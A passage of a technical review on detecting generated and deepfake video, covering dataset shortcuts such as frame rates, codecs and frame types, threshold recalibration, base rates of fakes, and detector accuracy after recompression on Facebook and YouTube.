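Benchmarks of generated video usually take their real clips from one or two archives and their fakes from a list of generators. The real clips therefore share those archives' frame rates, encoders and kinds of scene. This creates the problem of corpus identity, in which a detector can score well by recognising the archive. Güera and Delp's mixture of Hollywood clips and web Deepfakes made this possible, as did the collection on which Gan and colleagues' probe of width and height beat every detector.

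Researchers have found similar shortcuts in other media. *Fake or JPEG?* shows that detectors trained on GenImage, a set of real and generated pictures, learned differences in JPEG compression and image size. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldișor and colleagues found that fake clips in some collections begin with a short silence. Detectors trained on the real and fake labels in those collections failed once the silence was removed.

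Picture quality can also mislead a detector. According to *Real Data Lies*, the real videos used for training are typically of lower quality than the generated ones, so detectors learn to treat high quality as a sign of fakery. They do well on other low-quality real videos, which makes them appear to generalise, but fail on professional or ultra-high-definition footage. The paper proposes matching real and fake training clips in quality and covering the range from blurred to sharp.

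Detectors do not always learn to use an incidental difference between real and generated clips as a shortcut. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this for codecs in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, which introduces AIGVDBench, a benchmark with over 440,000 videos. They trained four networks twice, once with real clips in MPEG-4 and generated clips in H.264, and once with all clips in H.264. They then tested the networks on real clips in each codec. A network that had learned to treat H.264 as a sign of a fake would have flagged the real H.264 clips. All the accuracies were between 99.8% and 100%, so the mismatch made almost no difference.

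This shows that the networks didn't need the codec as a cue, but it doesn't show what they used instead. Scores so close to 100% suggest that the classes were very easy to separate. If Ma and colleagues trained on Open-Sora, the benchmark's default generator, the fakes were far smaller than the real clips, which were 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A difference in sharpness could then survive resizing and be enough to separate the classes by itself.

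### Frame types alone

Cakiroglu and colleagues, in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, measured corpus identity on four benchmarks: GenVidBench, AIGVDBench, GenVideo and Diffusion Video Forensics (DVF). GenVideo's validation set has real clips from only one collection, MSR-VTT, so they added a second, Kinetics-400.

The tests used three probes, simple programs that each draw on one kind of information. The first counts the I-, P- and B-frames listed in the file. The second calculates 13 statistics of the stored motion vectors. The third averages CLIP's description of the frames over the clip and reduces it to 13 numbers. A logistic regression turns each probe's numbers into a score, and each test uses a generator left out of the training data.

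The table shows how well the frame-type counts alone separated real from generated clips.

| Benchmark | Frames per second, real / generated | Median length in frames, real / generated | AUC, original files | AUC, same encoding and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenVidBench | 30 / 10 | 250 / 16 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| AIGVDBench | 30 / 24 | 158 / 33 | 0.997 | 0.633 |
| GenVideo with Kinetics-400 | 3–30 / 8 | 89 / 29 | 0.839 | 0.613 |
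| DVF | 30 / 8 | 484 / 36 | 0.893 | 0.625 |

For the last column, Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded every clip with libx264 at a CRF of 23, with a GOP of 12 frames, at 8 frames per second and 512 by 512 pixels. They also equalized the lengths by counting frames only up to the twelfth P- or B-frame with motion. Neither step was enough alone on AIGVDBench. With only the lengths equalized, the AUC was still 0.945, because the twelve frames included about nine P-frames in a real clip and about three in a generated one. With only the re-encoding, the AUC was 0.929.

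Some of the leak remained after both steps because libx264 still set each clip's frame types. The team therefore fixed the pattern, with two B-frames after every I- or P-frame and no extra I-frames at shot changes. The encoder also turns the last B-frames of a file into P-frames, so they kept only clips of at least two seconds. Every clip then had the same frame-type counts, which makes the AUC exactly 0.5. The length requirement excluded a third of the remaining AIGVDBench clips, including every clip from two generators.

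Most detectors analyse decoded pictures and never receive the frame types. The probe shows how differently the two classes were processed, and some of those differences affect the pixels.

### Repeated frames and missing movement

*AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening* (Internò, Geirhos and colleagues, 2025) presents ReStraV, a detector based on how a video changes over time. A neural network maps each frame to a point in its feature space, and ReStraV measures how the path through these points bends.

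ReStraV takes 24 frames from two seconds of video. A clip at 30 frames per second has 60 frames in that time, but one at 8 frames per second has only 16, so at least eight of the 24 must be repeats, and the path does not move at a repeat. In GenVidBench, the real clips run at 30 frames per second and most of the generated ones at 8 to 10, so the repeats appear almost entirely in the generated clips. Michels, Jorissen and Michiels (2026) identified this fault in *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection*. A single measurement that detects repeated frames came close to ReStraV's accuracy.

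When Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded every GenVidBench clip at 8 frames per second, real clips had repeated frames too, and the AUC of ReStraV's features fell from 0.85 to 0.60. Both figures come from the same clips and the same five generators. Part of the fall could be because changing the frame rate and size also removed signs of generation. On AIGVDBench, however, the same treatment raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.78, so it doesn't always make the features less useful.

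Repeated frames in real videos inflated the score of another detector, D3, which measures second differences. These are zero for an object that moves steadily through positions 0, 2 and 4. If each frame appears twice, the positions become 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4. The first differences are then 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and the second differences are 2, −2, 2, −2, even though the object's actual motion is still steady.

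GenVideo distributes its real clips from MSR-VTT at 3 frames per second, and D3's published code repeats their frames to reach 8, which the generated clips don't need. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) attributes the whole gap between D3's published results and the lower ones it reports for D3 to these repeats and to unequal numbers of real and generated clips. In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), D3 had an AUC of about 0.99 on ten generators when the real clips were the 3-frame-per-second version of MSR-VTT. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.87 with real clips at 24 frames per second, and 0.785 in a control that reduced both classes to 3 frames per second.

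Michels and colleagues found a further bias in the usual datasets, where generated clips move less from frame to frame than real ones. They report that all four motion-based detectors they tested fell to near-random performance on a dataset without this difference. Cakiroglu and colleagues summarise the result more cautiously, saying that three of the four fell to chance on a rebalanced set. A detector based on spatial frequencies stayed accurate on every dataset.

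Motion can still help distinguish real video from generated video. Cakiroglu and colleagues matched real clips with clips from CogVideo, one of the easier generators to detect, for the amount of motion. Their motion-vector detector had an AUC of 0.91 after matching and 0.90 before.

### Telling one real collection from another

Cakiroglu and colleagues estimated how much a detector's features reveal about origin by training the same logistic regression to separate two collections of real clips. Since all the clips are real, any AUC above 0.5 reflects differences in their source or processing. The researchers call this AUC the identity floor when both collections belong to the same benchmark.

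After the common re-encoding, motion vectors barely separated four collections of YouTube clips that had originally run at 30 frames per second (AUC 0.51 to 0.64). They separated AIGVDBench's real clips and MSR-VTT from all the others with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.98. CLIP separated every pair of the six collections, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.99. On GenVideo with Kinetics-400, motion vectors separated the two real collections better (AUC 0.976) than they separated real from generated video (0.806), and the team declined to rank detectors on that set.

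Only GenVidBench comes with two labelled real sources, so a floor can't be calculated for the other three benchmarks as published. As a further check, the classifier for each set of features was retrained on AIGVDBench.

| Features | GenVidBench, real against generated | GenVidBench, real against real | AIGVDBench, real against generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep, internal features | 0.999 | 0.777 | 0.999 |
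| WaveRep, frame scores | 0.996 | 0.534 | 0.981 |
| ReStraV | 0.931 | 0.586 | 0.673 |
| FVMD, a measure of motion quality | 0.880 | 0.574 | 0.606 |
| Optical flow from RAFT | 0.855 | 0.627 | 0.648 |
| CLIP | 0.852 | 0.766 | 0.750 |
| Motion vectors | 0.832 | 0.643 | 0.602 |
| D3 | 0.557 | 0.546 | 0.722 |

(ReStraV's 0.931 covers seven generators. The earlier 0.85 covers the five whose clips were long enough to survive the re-encoding.)

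WaveRep is the main evidence that a high score can be genuine. Both versions kept their scores on the second benchmark, and both stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 when every clip in both benchmarks went through the common re-encoding. The detector comes from *Seeing What Matters* (2025), which aims to detect traces that generators leave in the pixels rather than differences in content. Some of its training fakes are real videos passed through a generator's autoencoder, so the real and fake versions show the same scene. However, WaveRep's original training included two of the five AIGVDBench generators in this test.

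ReStraV, FVMD and optical flow each lost more than 0.2, while CLIP lost 0.10. Motion vectors lost 0.13 when the clips of both benchmarks went through the common re-encoding. Their larger drop in the table comes from comparing clips processed in different ways. ReStraV's average on AIGVDBench covers scores from about 0.23 on Open-Sora, where it ranked fakes as more real than real video, to 0.94 on its best generator. The floor did not predict these failures. FVMD and ReStraV had low floors and lost the most, while WaveRep's internal features had the highest floor in the table and lost nothing. Features may contain information about a clip's origin that the classifier doesn't rely on.

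Differences in subject matter between real and fake clips also explain little of the reported accuracy within a benchmark. AIGVDBench generates each fake from the description of a known real clip, so Cakiroglu and colleagues could compare the two. Pairing clips this way never lowered an AUC by more than 0.031 on AIGVDBench or DVF.

### A 5% threshold on other real videos

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested how well detection thresholds carry over to other data. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the real clips in the training benchmark, then applied it to six collections of real clips. Every flag counted in this table is therefore a mistake.

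| Features and training benchmark | Vript | HD-VG-130M | AIGVDBench | MSR-VTT | Kinetics-400 | DVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion vectors, AIGVDBench | 28% | 28% | 5% | 26% | 31% | 30% |
| CLIP, GenVidBench | 4% | 7% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| ReStraV, GenVidBench | 4% | 5% | 5% | 28% | 3% | 5% |
| ReStraV, AIGVDBench | 9% | 12% | 5% | 90% | 10% | 12% |
| WaveRep frame scores, GenVidBench | 5% | 4% | 7% | 7% | 3% | 27% |
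| WaveRep internal features, GenVidBench | 4% | 5% | 4% | 81% | 15% | 33% |
| WaveRep internal features, AIGVDBench | 10% | 12% | 5% | 100% | 60% | 48% |

GenVidBench takes its real clips from Vript and HD-VG-130M, so detectors trained on that benchmark wrongly flag about 5% of real clips from either source. Detectors make the most errors on MSR-VTT. The copies of its clips in GenVideo run at 3 frames per second and measure 298 by 224 pixels, a format similar to that of generated clips. A detector using WaveRep's internal features reached an AUC of 0.999 on AIGVDBench, but with a threshold set on that benchmark, it flagged every MSR-VTT clip as fake.

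Changing a video's format alone can cause such errors. ReStraV, trained on AIGVDBench, flagged 5% of that benchmark's real clips after an ordinary H.264 re-encoding, but 72% of the same clips after conversion to 8 frames per second. Using its frame scores, WaveRep flagged about a quarter of DVF's real clips in the original MPEG-4, but at most 6% after conversion to H.264. The codec therefore affects some detectors, though it made no difference to the four that Ma and colleagues tested.

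Training and testing on identically processed clips helped some detectors more than others. Under these conditions, WaveRep, using its frame scores, flagged at most 9% of any collection, but ReStraV, trained on AIGVDBench, still flagged 43% of MSR-VTT. The MSR-VTT clips contain repeated frames even after conversion from 3 to 8 frames per second.

### What recalibration costs

This can be fixed by choosing a new threshold using real videos from where the detector will be used. Cakiroglu and colleagues did this with half of the real clips in the new collection and tested it on the other half. Each detector's average false-positive rate returned to between 4.1% and 6.8%. Single runs varied more, from about 2% to 12% for the motion-vector detector.

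A stricter threshold also lets more fakes through. The table gives averages for detectors trained on one benchmark and applied to another.

| Features | Real clips flagged, old threshold | Fakes caught, old threshold | Fakes caught, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion vectors | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| ReStraV | 9% | 39% | 22% |
| CLIP | 9% | 40% | 35% |
| WaveRep, frame scores | 5% | 95% | 93% |
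| WaveRep, internal features | 8% | 99% | 99% |

Recalibration has almost no downside for WaveRep because its scores still separate real videos from fakes in the new collection. ReStraV's scores overlap much more there, so moving the threshold mostly replaces false alarms with missed fakes. Setting the new threshold requires real videos from the new source but no fakes. This is practical for a platform with a stock of trusted footage, but not for an examiner with only one clip of unknown origin.

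### When one video in a hundred is fake

The value of an alarm also depends on how common fakes are. If *p* is the share of videos that are fake, *d* the share of fakes a detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 1% of videos are fake and the detector catches 90% of them. The table follows 10,000 videos.

| | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 15% |
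|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Real videos flagged, out of 9,900 | 495 | 1,485 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 6% |
| The same share if half the videos were fake | 95% | 86% |

The last row resembles a typical test set, where a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 15% looks like a modest loss. On the platform, the same rise flags 990 more real clips as fake and catches no additional fakes. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be right. At that rate, a sample of 500 real clips would produce four or five mistakes, too few to measure the rate precisely.

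Recalibration doesn't solve this problem for a weak detector. At ReStraV's average rates in the previous table, about 4% of its alarms would be right with either the old or the new threshold. With the new one, the platform would review fewer videos but also find fewer fakes.

### What a sound test needs

Researchers should assign people and source videos to training, validation and test sets before extracting frames. Every fake should be in the same set as the footage it came from. Some generators should appear only in the test set, so that a detector can't succeed on their videos by recognising the output of a generator used in training.

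The real and fake clips also need the same codec, frame rate, size and length. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) introduces 140,000 clips with standardised bitrate, resolution, frame rate and content, though its fakes come from only two families of generator. For existing benchmarks, Cakiroglu and colleagues recommend re-encoding all the clips the same way and reporting the score again, along with the result of a probe that counts frame types. The scores before and after re-encoding both matter because re-encoding can remove evidence that a clip was generated as well as evidence of where it came from.

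A benchmark should include real video from at least two independently collected sources, with each clip labeled by source, so that others can measure how easily a detector tells the sources apart. Testing on a second benchmark, with different real clips and generators, shows whether the result holds elsewhere. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), detectors with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on public collections averaged only 0.44 to 0.57 on new fakes of crisis events.

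A lower AUC on the second benchmark doesn't show whether a detector got worse on real clips, fakes, or both. ReStraV, trained on GenVidBench, flagged 5% of AIGVDBench's real clips as fake, which was the intended rate, but caught only 22% of the fakes, compared with 92% on its own benchmark. CLIP got worse on both real and fake clips. Papers should therefore report the share of fakes caught and the false-positive rate at a threshold fixed beforehand, and also measure the false-positive rate on collections of real video unrelated to either benchmark.

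Few papers meet these requirements. Cakiroglu and colleagues checked a non-systematic sample of 20 papers on generated video. Nearly all tested on generators left out of training, and about half used a benchmark with independently collected real clips. Only two put every clip through the same encoding, only one fully checked what a trivial probe could learn from the files, and none fully tested whether its detector could tell two real collections apart.

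## Detection after recompression

Someone checking a suspicious video usually has a copy that a social network or messaging app has recompressed. Recompression can erase signs of forgery and leave the same compression marks on real and fake videos. A neural network trained only on clean files can then miss most fakes, but training on compressed copies restores much of its accuracy.

### What another encoding removes

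Generated skin often has less fine texture than real skin. The table shows a two-by-two pixel block of each kind as it is transformed and then quantized with the two step sizes used earlier (9 at a QP of 23, and 64 at a QP of 40). To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder in this example transforms the brightness values directly instead of a residual.

| | Real skin | Generated skin |
|---|---|---|
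| Before compression | 106, 98, 99, 105 | 103, 102, 101, 102 |
| After rounding with a step of 9 | 108, 99, 99, 108 | 104, 104, 104, 104 |
| After rounding with a step of 64 | 96, 96, 96, 96 | 96, 96, 96, 96 |

With a step of 9, the real skin keeps some texture while the generated skin becomes flat, so a detector can still tell them apart. With a step of 64, the two blocks are identical, so no detector could tell them apart. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this loss in c40 videos, which keep the overall shape of a face but lose much of its texture.

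Coarse rounding also creates edges between blocks. With a rounding step of 64, neighbouring blocks with average brightness levels of 102 and 113 come out at 96 and 128, so a gentle change in shading becomes a visible edge. H.264 reduces this effect by rounding only the difference from a prediction and by smoothing block edges afterwards, but some edges remain in both real and fake faces.

Compression can give a real face the same flaws as a fake one. *Detecting Compressed Deepfake Videos in Social Networks Using Frame-Temporality Two-Stream Convolutional Network* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2021) shows a real face with separate teeth and a fake face whose teeth have merged into a white blob. After compression, the real face's teeth also merge into a blob.

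Resizing a video or changing its frame rate affects the evidence from motion. If a platform shrinks the picture to 64% of its width, a one-pixel tremble becomes 0.64 pixels. Lowering the frame rate can remove a brief flicker. If a face moves steadily by two pixels per frame at 25 frames per second, and a program converts the video to 10 frames per second and back by dropping and repeating frames, the face will stay still for two or three frames at a time and then jump four or six pixels.

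| | Position of the face in 11 successive frames |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 |
| After conversion to 10 frames per second and back | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 10, 10, 10, 14, 14, 20 |

After this conversion, the face stands still and then jumps by four or six pixels, even in a genuine video. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) includes the conversion in a severe test, along with noise removal and three rounds of H.264 or H.265 encoding at a CRF of 33. Another test sends videos through YouTube and then through compression like WhatsApp's. Forgers can also process a video to mislead a detector.

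Delivery-style encoding also usually erases the frame-size pulse of generated video. It adds traces of double encoding, but genuine uploads have those too.

### Xception at three compression levels

Xception's results on FaceForensics++ are the usual baseline. Rössler and colleagues reported in 2019 that the network classified 99.26% of single frames correctly on raw video, 95.73% on c23 and 81.00% on c40. The 86.86% given earlier for c40 probably comes from a different training run.

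In *Robust deepfake detection in compressed videos with scalable network strategies* (2026), Perelli, Micheletto and colleagues trained one Xception network on frames compressed at many levels. They also tested a version with a second output that estimates how strongly a frame has been compressed. The table lists their results beside those of the 2019 baseline and the 3D landmark method of Chen and colleagues.

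| Detector | Scored by | Raw | c23 | c40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, Rössler and colleagues | Frame | 99.26% | 95.73% | 81.00% |
| Xception, mixed compression, Perelli and colleagues | Frame | 97.22% | 93.13% | 80.82% |
| The same, with the second output | Frame | 99.45% | 94.66% | 84.23% |
| The same, with the second output | Video | 99.71% | 96.45% | 89.11% |
| 3D trajectories, Chen and colleagues | Video | – | 98.48% | 97.47% |

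Seven years after the baseline, Xception still makes many more errors on c40 than on c23. Its c40 accuracy of 80.82% is less than one percentage point above the 80% it would score by labelling every video "fake", because the test set has four fakes for every real video. Its AUC of 0.88 at c40 is the only evidence that it did better than labelling everything "fake".

The lead of the landmark method is hard to judge, because Chen and colleagues split the videos differently.

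### When training and test videos differ

The results above come from networks trained on video with compression similar to that of the test video. To test detection when the compression differs, Perelli and colleagues trained MobileNetV3Small, a CNN with about a million weights, on one of three compression levels at a time and tested it on all three. They labeled each video by majority vote over 100 of its frames, but the AUCs in the table are for single frames.

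| Training videos | Measure | Tested on raw | Tested on c23 | Tested on c40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Video accuracy | 99.9% | 37.9% | 34.6% |
| Raw | AUC | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.580 |
| c23 | Video accuracy | 97.3% | 96.9% | 66.8% |
| c23 | AUC | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.782 |
| c40 | Video accuracy | 83.1% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| c40 | AUC | 0.834 | 0.857 | 0.850 |

The network trained on raw video classified raw video almost perfectly but failed on both compressed versions. With four fakes for every real video, an accuracy of 34.6% means that it missed at least 57% of the fakes, or 82% if it labelled every real video correctly. The signs it had learned to associate with fakes were evidently missing from the compressed files. It may have relied partly on the rounding pattern that YouTube's encoder left in the real faces. Generated faces lack this pattern, and encoding the video again disturbs it.

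The two failures have different causes. On c23 the AUC was still 0.824, so the network scored most fakes above most real frames, and a new threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy. On c40 the AUC was only 0.580, which is too low for any threshold to make the scores useful.

Training on c40 gave the most even results but reduced accuracy on clean video. The network had learned not to rely on fine detail, and it gained little when that detail was present. Zhao and colleagues likewise found it difficult to train one model that works well on both high- and low-definition video.

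A network trained on the original Celeb-DF files was 98.7% accurate on originals, 98.1% at c23 and 51.2% at c40. Perelli and colleagues compared bitrates and found that the original files resemble videos encoded at a CRF between 15 and 20, so the "raw" training data already had compression close to c23.

### Uploading to Facebook and YouTube

A social network may resize a video as well as compress it, and it doesn't usually publish its settings. Marcon, Pasquini and Boato (2021) therefore tested real uploads in *Detection of Manipulated Face Videos over Social Networks*. They uploaded the 280 validation and test videos of FaceForensics++, each in one real and five fake versions, to both Facebook and YouTube, which produced 3,360 shared videos. Facebook reduced the resolution by an average factor of 0.8 and YouTube by 0.64.

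They trained Xception, InceptionV3 and DenseNet on c23 videos that had not been shared, with a separate network for each kind of fake. On frames from before the upload, all three classified more than 96% correctly for four kinds of fake, but at most 92% for NeuralTextures. These tests had equal numbers of real and fake frames, so guessing would get 50% right.

After the upload, accuracy hardly changed for DeepFakes but fell for other kinds of fakes. On Facebook, the networks did worst on FaceShifter and NeuralTextures. On YouTube, they also did noticeably worse on Face2Face and FaceSwap.

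Marcon and colleagues then continued training each network on shared copies of the validation videos, 140 real and 140 fake. This fine-tuning raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. The table gives the accuracies on shared test videos after fine-tuning.

| Network and platform | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | FaceShifter | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, Facebook | 96.5% | 94.4% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 82.3% |
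| Xception, YouTube | 97.0% | 94.9% | 94.4% | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| DenseNet, Facebook | 93.8% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 95.4% | 77.8% |
| DenseNet, YouTube | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 96.5% | 83.5% |

NeuralTextures changes only the mouth region, so a detector has less altered skin to examine and compression can destroy a larger share of the evidence. Combining all the frames of a video still helped, giving fairly high AUCs for both NeuralTextures and FaceShifter.

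Fine-tuning made the networks less accurate on unshared videos, mainly for FaceShifter and NeuralTextures, the kinds of fake for which sharing had reduced accuracy most. Each network was also specialised for one platform and one kind of fake, and an examiner often knows neither. Marcon and colleagues did not test a platform that was absent from the training data.

### Imitating a platform's encoder

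Collecting shared videos takes a long time. YouTube accepted at most 15 uploads a day from Marcon and colleagues, so uploading their 1,680 YouTube videos at that rate would take 112 days. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a platform's settings from fewer than 50 uploads per resolution, then apply those settings to other videos on their own computer.

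For each upload, their program compares the original with the file that the platform returned. It encodes the original at the returned file's resolution, raising the CRF from 21 in steps of one until the bitrate is no higher than the returned file's or the CRF reaches 50. If the returned file uses 800 kilobits per second, and the program's files use 840 at a CRF of 27 and 770 at 28, the estimated CRF is 28. The program averages the estimates for each output resolution and uses these averages to compress any number of training videos.

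Matching the bitrate does not reproduce everything a platform does to a video. The program keeps each training video's original frame rate, for example, so training on the copies does not prepare a detector for dropped frames. Two encoders can also distribute the same number of bits differently across a picture.

Even so, the imitation worked well. Montibeller and colleagues trained four CNNs on unshared videos, then fine-tuned them on either the actual uploads from 2021 or imitations of them. Before fine-tuning, the networks recognised real Facebook videos about as well as they did afterwards, but they missed many more fakes. Both kinds of fine-tuning reduced the number of missed fakes by a similar amount.

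The main exception was NeuralTextures on YouTube. Networks fine-tuned on imitated uploads detected fewer of these fakes than networks fine-tuned on real uploads, but correctly identified more of the genuine videos. Montibeller and colleagues suspect that the fixed threshold of 0.5 was unsuitable, which would explain both differences.

They repeated the experiment with new uploads in 2025. On Bluesky, where they could upload the whole validation set, the results were close to the earlier ones. Facebook and YouTube limited them to 50 of the 140 validation videos in each class, and the imitation was less consistent there. They link this to having few videos at some resolutions, which makes the average CRF unreliable.

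### Three detectors that seemed immune

In a University of Turku master's thesis, *Assessing Deepfake Detection Models*, Liyana Gamage (2025) concluded more optimistically that three already trained detectors are insensitive to a lower bitrate. Gamage ran them on five collections, each without added compression and at H.264 settings of 23 and 40. The detectors were CLRNet, the convolutional LSTM described earlier; Convolutional Cross Efficient ViT, which combines a CNN with a Transformer; and BA-TFD+, which looks for altered passages within a video.

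The AUCs below, from some of the 45 tests, support a narrower conclusion.

| Detector and collection | No added compression | Setting 23 | Setting 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLRNet, DeeperForensics | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| CLRNet, Celeb-DF | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cross Efficient ViT, DeeperForensics | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Cross Efficient ViT, Celeb-DF | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| BA-TFD+, LAV-DF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

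On Celeb-DF, CLRNet and Cross Efficient ViT performed no better than chance even before compression, so compression could hardly make their results worse. CLRNet was also close to chance on two other collections. It worked only on DeeperForensics, where its AUC stayed the same after compression, which is evidence of robustness on that type of video. Cross Efficient ViT lost about a tenth of its AUC on the same collection. BA-TFD+ did best on LAV-DF, which included some of its training data, but the share of fakes it detected there fell from 98.6% to 83.0% at a compression setting of 40.

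On Celeb-DF, Cross Efficient ViT labeled almost every video "fake", with a recall of at least 98% and a precision of about 0.5. Liyana Gamage considers it the best detector at handling unfamiliar datasets because its F1 score stayed near 0.67. But on a test with equal numbers of real and fake videos, a program that labels everything "fake" would also score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

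It is unclear what the thesis's AUCs for BA-TFD+ measure. One of them is 0.96 on a collection that contains only fakes, but an AUC can't be calculated without real videos to compare with the fakes. Otherwise, the detector's steady AUCs of 0.84 to 0.89 on three unfamiliar collections would be better evidence of robustness.

### A detector built for compressed video

Hu and colleagues designed their detector for compressed video. It has two separately trained streams, one for faces in single frames and one for changes over time.

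The face stream uses only I-frames, which each contain a complete picture and are few enough to make training faster. A program crops each face to 256 by 256 pixels, once tightly and once with some surroundings. Hu and colleagues removed videos in which the program had detected another object as a face, such as a round traffic sign. The crops go to a version of Meso-4, the small CNN from MesoNet.

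They made this network even smaller to keep it from learning compression noise. Its third pooling step keeps the largest value in each 4-by-4 square instead of each 2-by-2 square. If the rest of Meso-4 stays the same, the hidden layer then receives 256 values instead of 1,024, and the network has 15,689 weights instead of 27,977.

The next step is pruning, which removes connections with small weights. After some training, the program multiplies the standard deviation of each layer's weights by a chosen constant, and deletes weights whose magnitude is below the result. In a layer with weights of 0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02 and −0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.53, so a constant of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.13, and the program deletes −0.05 and 0.02. It then retrains the remaining weights to make up for the loss, and repeats the process until the share of surviving connections settles.

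The other stream uses the residuals, or corrections, stored for P-frames. Hu and colleagues expect the flicker of a swapped face to affect them. The program divides the video into three segments and takes one residual picture of 224 by 224 pixels from each. Each picture covers the whole frame, since the face stream already concentrates on the face. ResNet-18 scores the three pictures, and the program averages the scores.

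The program converts each stream's output into probabilities for fake and real, then adds them across the two streams. If the face stream gives 0.7 for fake and 0.3 for real, and the residual stream gives 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are 1.1 for fake and 0.9 for real, so the program labels the video fake. Hu and colleagues also tried weighted sums, which did better on DeepFakes, but the plain sum of probabilities worked better in most cases.

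In tests on c40 videos, the two streams together were more accurate than either alone, and both the larger pooling squares and the pruning helped. Hu and colleagues also trained the detector on c23 and tested it on c40, then did the reverse, and report only a slight loss of accuracy in both directions. The detector did better than those they compared it with, except that Xception did better on DeepFakes when trained on c40 and tested on c23.

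A slight loss from c23 to c40 is unusual, given that the small network of Perelli and colleagues lost 30 percentage points. The tests differ, however, because Hu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each kind of fake. They explain the slight loss by saying that pruning prevents overfitting and that the residuals carry temporal information that compression does not affect. The claim about residuals is doubtful, because an encoder rounds them directly, and at a QP of 40 many of them become zero. Those that remain may depend as much on how the encoder compressed the video as on the face.

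The design at least needs little computation. Its two streams take about 55 million and 363 million operations, while two 3D CNNs in the same comparison take 77 billion and 222 billion. However, it does not transfer well to kinds of fake it was not trained on. A version trained on NeuralTextures was only 70.56% accurate on DeepFakes.

### What the remedies cost

Training on compressed copies is the most direct remedy, but it is harder with video than with photographs. A program can compress a photograph on demand during training, but a video encoder predicts each frame from others and so has to process the whole clip. Perelli and colleagues therefore encoded every training video in advance at all 31 CRF values from 15 to 45. For each of 100 frames per video, they used the raw version and two compressed versions chosen at random.

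Encoding each video at only two random settings and taking all its compressed frames from those saves storage. The larger set needs about 15.5 times as much, and its benefit was small. With the larger set, Xception's average AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.952 and MobileNetV3Small's from 0.926 to 0.931, but accuracy per video fell slightly for two of the four networks.

The second output, which estimates the CRF, needs far fewer resources, adding about 40,000 weights and almost no computation to MobileNetV3Small. During training, the program adds the error in this estimate to the error in the real-or-fake label, so the network learns to measure compression instead of treating it as noise. Accuracy per video rose from 84.5% to 87.7% on c40 and from 93.0% to 95.4% on c23.

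The version with the second output had the higher AUC in all five training runs, which would happen once in 32 times if the two versions were equally good. Some of the gain may come from the additional layers in front of the real-or-fake output rather than from estimating compression. The estimate is still useful because it lets an examiner give less weight to a verdict on a heavily compressed frame.

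Pruning makes a network smaller and can discourage it from learning noise, but it needs several rounds of training and doesn't restore detail that an encoder has removed.

Distillation has the same limit. A "teacher" network learns from clean video, and a "student" network receives compressed copies of the same frames. The student learns to predict the correct labels and to match the teacher's features or scores. This can help it detect faint traces that it would not learn to use from labels alone. Training requires a clean copy of every training video and runs both networks, but detection uses only the student.

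Distillation cannot help when recompression makes a real block and a generated one identical, as it does with the skin blocks at the start of this section. The teacher can separate the clean blocks, and might give the real one a score of 0.1 for being fake and the generated one 0.9. After rounding with a step of 64, the student receives the same four pixels in both cases, so it has to give both the same score, and the best compromise is 0.5.

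Geometric features, such as those in FAMM and the 3D method of Chen and colleagues, partly avoid the effects of recompression because facial landmarks remain visible after skin texture is lost. However, these detectors depend on landmark software and ignore texture that might have been enough to identify a fake in a file that had not been recompressed.

An identity check can avoid recompression. When a bank asks a customer to film their face, its app can take uncompressed frames directly from the camera. A CNN then only has to detect whether the frames have been compressed. If they have, someone has probably fed a video file into the app instead of using the camera. The method needs no examples of particular forgeries, but it would miss a program that generates a fake face live and passes it on uncompressed. It also does not work on videos that are already online.

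### Generated video at a CRF of 28

Some evidence of generated video survives moderate compression. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection*, pass a clip through the autoencoder of Wan2.1 and subtract the rebuilt frames from the originals. A 3D CNN classifies the differences, called reconstruction errors. If *r*ₜ is the error at frame *t*, the first layer calculates

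W₁ ∗ *r*ₜ + W₂ ∗ *r*ₜ₋₁ + W₃ ∗ *r*ₜ₋₂

where each W is a small filter that training adjusts. Filters that simply multiply the three errors by 1, −2 and 1 would give the second difference, the quantity that D3 measures on ordinary frames. The learned filters can combine such changes with patterns inside each frame.

An autoencoder normally learns only to rebuild its input, so its errors on real and generated clips may not differ. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a small set of weights to the autoencoder and trained them together with the classifier. On HRFVideo, a set of clips from five recent generators, this raised the average AUC from 0.81 to 0.94. Training used 139,002 clips, half of them real, and none came from the collections used in the final tests.

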